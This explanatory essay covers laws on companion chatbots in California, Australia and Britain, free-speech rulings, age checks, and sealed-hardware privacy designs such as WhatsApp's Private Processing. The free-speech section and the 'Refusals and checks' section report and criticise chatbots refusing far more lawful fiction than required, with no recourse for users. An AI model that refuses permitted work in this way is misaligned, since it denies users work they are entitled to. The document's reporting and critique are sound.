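California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes customer-service bots and most simple voice assistants. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

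The law gives operators extra duties towards users they know are minors. At least every three hours, the chatbot must remind these users to take a break and that it is not human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. These duties depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never asks about age may owe less to the children who use its service. As an adult, the man may continue even the most cruel role-play with Mia, as long as the chatbot does not encourage him to harm himself.

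SB 243 requires software to examine what people type, since a chatbot cannot respond to a suicidal statement it has not detected, but it does not require a person to read the chat. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying the users. A company could do that with a tally. It may still keep the conversations, because people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and the log would be the company's best evidence that it had shown the referral.

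In Australia, companies draft industry codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registers and enforces them. The codes on age-restricted material have covered companion chatbots since 9 March 2026, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Services whose chatbots could produce sexually explicit material, serious violence or encouragement of self-harm must protect children from it, which may mean checking users' ages or changing what the chatbot can generate. Unlike the British rules on pornography, the codes cover text, so they apply to Mia's scenes. An adult can still have those scenes but may have to prove his age first.

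| Rules | Whom they bind | Main duties | Does software have to examine chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British rules on pornography, in force | Services that display or generate pornographic images, video or audio | Age checks | Not if the service checks every user's age |
| British rules on illegal AI content, planned for 2027 | AI services that ministers choose | Probably to assess and reduce the risk of illegal output | Probably, to block illegal requests and replies |
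| California's SB 243, in force | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclosure, suicide prevention, extra protection for known minors | Yes, to detect suicidal statements |
| Australian codes, in force | Online services, including companion chatbots | Protecting children from sexual, violent and self-harm material | Depends on whether the service checks ages or filters replies |

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

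Companies can object that these rules restrict speech. An American court considered a version of this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, claiming among other things that the app was a defective product. Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment protected the characters' words and its users had a right to receive them.

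In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit go ahead. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. She also allowed the product claims so far as they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

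Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and similar ones from other families, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges. An appeals court has since put Minnesota's ban on nudification tools on hold while xAI challenges it on free-speech grounds. That order is temporary and concerns images, so it does not settle whether a chatbot's text is speech.

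Conway's doubt is hard to accept as a general rule. If a chatbot's words were not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and readers would have no grounds to challenge the ban. The user's right to receive the words is a better basis for protection, because no one has to decide whether a model speaks. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The decision did not depend on the foreign publishers' rights, because the law burdened the Americans who wanted to read the material.

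Recognising that right would not defeat every rule for chatbots. A law could require the service to remind the man that Mia is a machine, or to offer him a crisis line, without restricting what he reads or stopping him from continuing the conversation. A ban on cruel scenes would restrict what he can read because of its content, and after *Brown*, the case about violent video games, an American court should be far more sceptical of it.

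British users have a right to receive information and ideas under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, though the state may restrict it on grounds that include protecting health and morals. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) argues that platforms engage users' right to free expression when they act to meet their duties under the Act. The state is therefore partly responsible when a chatbot refuses a request because its operator fears a fine from Ofcom, whereas a user can complain only to Anthropic if Claude will not write a scene because Anthropic dislikes it.

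Smith also insists that users, like companies, should be able to foresee what the law requires. A chatbot operator has a reason to make that difficult, because Ofcom can fine it for allowing too much illegal content, but it is unlikely to lose anything by refusing too much lawful fiction. The operator may therefore refuse far more than the law requires and never tell users where its limits are. Regulators could reduce the problem by judging a company's precautions as a whole instead of each reply, and by checking how often it refuses lawful requests.

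### Protecting children without limiting adults

Children provide the strongest case for regulating the service. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults. Some children and adults use them for companionship. Mill applied his harm principle only to adults. A law can also change how a chatbot behaves without punishing a lonely 14-year-old for what he types into it.

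Britain is planning separate rules for minors. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) says the government will bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content and stop other chatbots from offering them sexual role-play. The government intends to introduce the regulations by July 2027. Ministers are also considering compulsory breaks for under-18s and limits on chatbots that give mental health advice, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government announces social media curfews and anti addiction controls* (2026).

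These plans would require adults to prove their age for some features, but would not forbid them anything. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) explains that general chatbots would have to verify that a user is over 18 before enabling sexually explicit features. Mia's user would have to prove his age before a sexual scene, even one in text, which the current rules on pornography exempt. A non-sexual beating would probably require no proof of age, although many parents would be at least as worried about a child reading it.

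Children may also move to worse services. When Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, smaller developers set up services for the displaced teenagers and advertised them on social media. CMS describes such services as cheap to run and generally far less safe. It also reports that critics object that the British plan may miss general companion apps, which can foster emotional dependency too. Ministers could instead regulate how chatbots are designed, though CMS expects difficulties with that as well. California's reminders and crisis referrals are closer to that approach, and an adult whom a company mistakes for a child loses little under them.

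Where rules differ by age, companies have to find out who is a child, and each method reduces adults' privacy to some extent. Checking a passport or a bank record can link a person's legal name to the service. Estimating age from a selfie doesn't have to reveal a name, but the estimates are too uncertain for people near 18, so services often require an estimated age of around 25 and ask younger adults for more proof. Companies can also infer age from behaviour. OpenAI began doing this in ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as the hours at which someone is active, and adults whom it wrongly treats as teenagers can verify their age. Inferring age this way spares most people an identity check but requires the company to observe everyone's behaviour.

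For many users the check adds little to what the operator already knows, since they have given it their name, date of birth and card number. It matters most to someone who uses a free service under an invented name because he does not want his fantasies linked to him. Identity documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, collected mainly to settle disputes about age. A thief who obtained both the documents and the logs of a companion service would know the real name of the person who wrote each scene.

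American courts are likely to accept age checks for sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law for pornographic websites because it saw the burden on adults as incidental to keeping children from material that is obscene for them. Violence without sex is not in that category, so *Paxton* gives much less support to a state that requires proof of age before someone can role-play a beating. *Lamont* weighs against age checks. Readers in that case had to return a card that identified them to the government as people who wanted communist literature, and the Court thought this would deter them. An age check that identifies users only to a company is less threatening, but the government may later obtain the company's records.

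A better-designed age check would keep a user's identity separate from his use of the chatbot. An independent service could confirm that someone is over 18 and issue a token containing only that fact, without learning which chatbot he wants to use. The chatbot's operator would see the token but not his name. The British rules on pornography do not require this separation. They require companies to record how they considered privacy law when choosing a method, and to publish a summary of the methods they use. Data protection law limits what companies may keep, but an adult who wants to remain anonymous would be safer if the operator never received his identity.

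## Chatbots whose operator cannot read the conversation

An operator cannot leak a user's name or conversation if it never has access to them. Companies log chats because they built their services to do so, but they could instead delete the text early, promise a customer not to store it, or run the model on hardware that their own staff cannot access. Users can also avoid the company by running a model at home. These designs differ in who could read a conversation and in what the police or a litigant could still obtain.

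| Design | Who can technically read the text | What the user has to trust | What a court order could still obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | The operator, until it deletes its copy | The operator's staff and its deletion | Any copy that still exists, and later chats if the court forbids deletion |
| Zero-retention contract | The operator, while the model replies | The operator's promise | Later chats, if the court orders recording, and the customer's own copies |
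| Sealed hardware | Only the user, if it works as designed | The chip makers, the server software and the app | Some connection data, and copies on the user's device |
| Local model | The user, and anyone with access to the machine | The machine and the program that runs the model | Whatever the user saved |

### Temporary chats and zero retention

An operator can read a temporary chat for as long as it keeps a copy, which at OpenAI can be up to 30 days. Heise's *Confer* points out that a promise not to train on the chat does not change this. A temporary chat mainly protects the user against someone who tries to obtain it months later. A court can remove that protection by ordering the company to stop deleting chats, as one did to OpenAI in its dispute with The New York Times.

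Under a zero-retention contract, the operator promises a customer, usually a business, not to store prompts or replies once the model has answered. OpenAI said that the order in the Times case did not affect customers with such an agreement. But OpenAI's computers still handle those customers' text in readable form, and a judge might order a company to start recording one customer's traffic, much as judges authorise wiretaps. The promise also binds only the company that makes it, so a companion app could buy zero-retention access to a model and still log every scene with Mia on its own servers.

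Some services hide the writer's identity but not the text. Duck.ai removes users' IP addresses before forwarding their prompts to the companies that run the models, according to Jazlan and colleagues. Those companies can read the neighbour story but can't easily tell who wrote it unless the writer mentions his own name or street.

### Sealed hardware, step by step

Encryption normally protects a prompt only on its way to the server, because the model needs readable text to work on. A trusted execution environment is a walled-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. WhatsApp's system, described in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) and updated in October 2026, uses one as follows:

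1. When the server starts, its AMD processor measures the software by computing a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the digest with a key specific to that chip.
2. The user's phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD and that the server's answer includes a random number the phone has just sent, which shows that the answer is new. It also checks that an outside company, Cloudflare, has recorded the digest in a log. If a check fails, the phone sends no prompt.
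3. The phone encrypts the prompt with a one-time key that only the phone and the sealed server hold. While the system is choosing a server, a relay run by another company, Fastly, hides the phone's IP address, so that Meta can't steer a particular user to a rigged machine.
4. The model runs in protected memory. The processor encrypts its main memory, so an administrator who copied it would get only scrambled data.
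5. The server sends back an encrypted reply and keeps nothing. The phone has to send the earlier conversation again with every new message.

The log is necessary because a valid signature proves which software is running, but not that the software does what Meta says it does. Meta has committed to releasing the code behind the log's entries to eligible researchers, who can check that it does not copy prompts. But Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private, so the researchers cannot fully check which requests the chatbot will refuse.

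Sealing a model does not have to make it much slower. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) tested a similar design on NVIDIA's H100 chips and found the delay negligible for models about the size of Qwen-32B (32 billion weights) or larger. Companies have other reasons to prefer chats they can read, because they cannot use sealed ones to train models or choose advertisements. According to Axios, Apple's sealed system can also limit how much of a user's history the company can use to personalise answers.

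### Sealed systems in use

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody but the user be able to see the data, "not even Apple staff", even while the server is working on it. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips, but not all the protections were in place there at the start. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says they would be "gradually ramping" up during a summer preview. The system does not cover requests that a user chooses to send to ChatGPT.

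Google followed with a similar system in November 2025. Its *Private AI Compute* describes using the system for features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. The system does not prevent Google from reading conversations with the ordinary Gemini chatbot.

WhatsApp first used Private Processing for tasks such as summarising unread messages. In May 2026, Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat, a chatbot mode that WhatsApp planned to roll out over the following months. Quartz (2026) reports that a session ends when the user leaves the app or locks the phone. Someone who wanted to continue the neighbour story the next evening would have to save the earlier chapters and paste them back in.

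Confer is a chatbot created by Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, it encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device, and people with the expertise can check the server's code. In a March 2026 post, Marlinspike announced that he would build Confer's technology into Meta AI while Confer stayed independent. Muffett quotes the post in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*.

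### Ways to break the seal

Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The server loaded some settings after the chip had computed the digest. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to load a program that recorded every message, and phones would still have accepted the server as genuine.

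The server's proof of identity also contained nothing unique to each connection. An attacker who broke into one server once could have copied its proof and keys and reused them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta added the random number in response. Before the launch, it fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly, and explained why it left the other eight, all minor, unfixed.

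Google's system has had outside review too. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security firm NCC Group found that an attacker could, under certain conditions, identify users from the timing of traffic through the relay that hides IP addresses. Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group (2025) did not review the AMD platform that part of the system runs on, so its review provides little evidence about attacks on the chips.

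Some gaps remain by design or because of the hardware. According to Meta, the NVIDIA chips it uses do not encrypt their memory, or the links between chips when a model runs on several. If the chatbot searches the web, it sends a query of up to 100 characters out of the sealed server in readable form. Users can turn searching off, and Meta does not attach their identity to the query, but a query containing a colleague's name would still reveal who the conversation was about.

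The chip makers are harder to guard against. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who objected that the manufacturer of a sealed chip holds the keys and could share access if compelled. Meta also treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as an attack its design cannot defeat. In Google's data centres, Apple requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak user data, so an attacker would have to compromise more than one manufacturer.

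Unmitigated Risk (2026) supports sealed hardware but reports that its record of vulnerabilities grows every year. Even so, the known attacks generally require a malicious insider with unusual skill, a compromised chip or physical access to the machine, whereas a contractor needs only a login to read an ordinary log. Sealed hardware greatly reduces the number of people who could read the neighbour story, although Meta's claim that no one can read it is too strong.

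### Court orders against a sealed system

If Incognito Chat works as designed, police with a warrant for last month's conversations would get no text from Meta. They could search the user's phone for copies. They might also get some connection data, because certain requests reach Meta with the user's IP address visible after the relay step.

A government could instead order the company to change the system. If Meta altered the server software, the digest would change, and phones would not connect unless the new digest was in the log, where researchers could notice it. The app would be easier to change, because Meta writes WhatsApp, which carries out the checks on the phone. A new version could copy the prompt before encrypting it. Researchers might find the copying too, but probably only after some users had installed the new version.

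American courts have not settled whether they can force a company to write software that bypasses its own privacy protections. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then dropped the case when it found another way in. A company's design can protect users from routine demands, but the law could still require the company to change that design.

### Models on the user's own machine

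When a model runs on the user's own computer, there is no operator whom a court could order to hand over the conversation. The police would need to search the computer. In the Seventh Circuit's states, the Constitution bars charging someone for possessing even obscene virtual images at home. Users still have to trust the program that runs the model, which could send text elsewhere, and everyone who has access to the computer.

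The best downloadable models are now close to the best commercial ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on benchmarks whose questions are secret, compared with four to six months on those whose questions are public.

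Most people cannot run the largest of these models at home. A model needs roughly this much memory:

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz. Even compressed to four bits per weight, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good home computer has. At the same compression, a model with 32 billion weights would need about 16 gigabytes, which a gaming computer can manage. The home user's model is therefore further behind than these comparisons of the largest models suggest, although a less capable model can still write a story about a neighbour. A user who rents a bigger computer relies on a company again, and that company may be able to read the text unless the rented machine is sealed.

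### A company with nothing to report

The operator of a sealed chatbot can't read its conversations, so it can't warn anyone about them. If Jesse Van Rootselaar had used a sealed chatbot before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, nobody at the company would have seen what she wrote, and her victims' families could not have found out afterwards what the chatbot had told her.

If neither the user nor Meta can retrieve a conversation, a bereaved family may have no evidence of whether the chatbot contributed to a death. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert, thinks questions to an AI should stay private but sees a risk that nobody will be accountable for its answers, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Irretrievable chats benefit Meta as well as the user, so Meta's interest in them is not only the user's privacy.

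Sealed chats would also reduce reports of child sexual abuse material. An American operator would not break the reporting law by failing to see such material, because the law does not require it to search. Incognito Chat limits the problem by handling only text. *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026) reports that users cannot upload or generate pictures. This limit is sensible because someone could use a sealed image generator to undress a colleague in a photograph, and the operator would have no record to identify that user.

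Logs are useful mainly against people who keep using the most convenient service. Defenders of sealed chats can argue that monitoring catches little because a careful criminal will use a local model anyway, but many dangerous people are not careful. Van Rootselaar, for example, opened another ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her. Sealed chats would therefore hinder investigators most if they became the default.

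### Refusals and checks that report to nobody

A chatbot can still refuse requests when its operator cannot read the conversation. Will Cathcart, who runs WhatsApp, told reporters that Incognito Chat steers users towards helpful information, then declines to answer and eventually stops responding (Chan). Other software inside the sealed server can also check the conversation. NCC Group (2025) reviewed one example, a separate "Output Guard" model in WhatsApp's message-summarising system. Meta designed Private Processing so that the company cannot learn the results of such checks.

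This kind of check can stop the chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb, and it could give a suicidal user the number of a crisis line. It could also meet most of California's requirements for companion chatbots, although the operator would need to release an anonymous count from the sealed server for the annual report. But the company cannot follow up on refusals, so someone who has been refused 50 times can start again without the company knowing that he is trying or which trick finally worked. A company in that position has reason to make its model refuse too much, and Cathcart said that Incognito Chat would err on the side of caution. If the chatbot rejects a novelist's harmless scene, the novelist can't ask a person at Meta to look at it.

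An operator could also program the sealed server to release a conversation to human reviewers when a classifier flags it. Researchers could see that rule in the published code, so users would at least know about it. But a conversation would lose its privacy whenever the classifier flagged it by mistake, and most flags are mistakes when threats are rare.

Another proposal, already debated for encrypted messaging, is to check the text or picture on the user's device before encrypting it. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, and would alert the company after a certain number of matches. Security researchers objected that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as political ones, and that users could not tell. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

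The objection is stronger for conversations because there is no list of the sentences that precede a murder. The phone would have to classify new text and report its owner based on the result.

Advocates of scanning reply that encryption leaves victims unprotected, and scanning does conflict with encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. Open Terms Archive's *Built to fail* describes this as structurally incompatible with proactive scanning by the platform. Meta ended end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages on 8 May 2026, over the objections of the Global Encryption Coalition (2026), then moved in the opposite direction five days later by announcing Incognito Chat.

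Encrypted messages and sealed chats also carry different risks. A child who receives a threatening message on WhatsApp can show it to a parent or report it, even though Meta can't read it. Only the user sees a conversation with a model, so nobody else can report it. But a sealed text chat cannot by itself deliver a threat to a child or circulate a child's picture. The case for giving the company access therefore rests mostly on the rare people who reveal a plan to do harm and on users whom the chatbot harms. The app could help those harmed users without giving the company access by letting users keep an encrypted copy that they or their heirs could open.

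Checks that run on a device are easier to defend when the result stays on the device. Apple's phones can blur a nude picture sent to a child and offer help without telling Apple. A chatbot app could pause before a user uploads a stranger's photograph, or show a crisis line's number. But someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer can remove the check.
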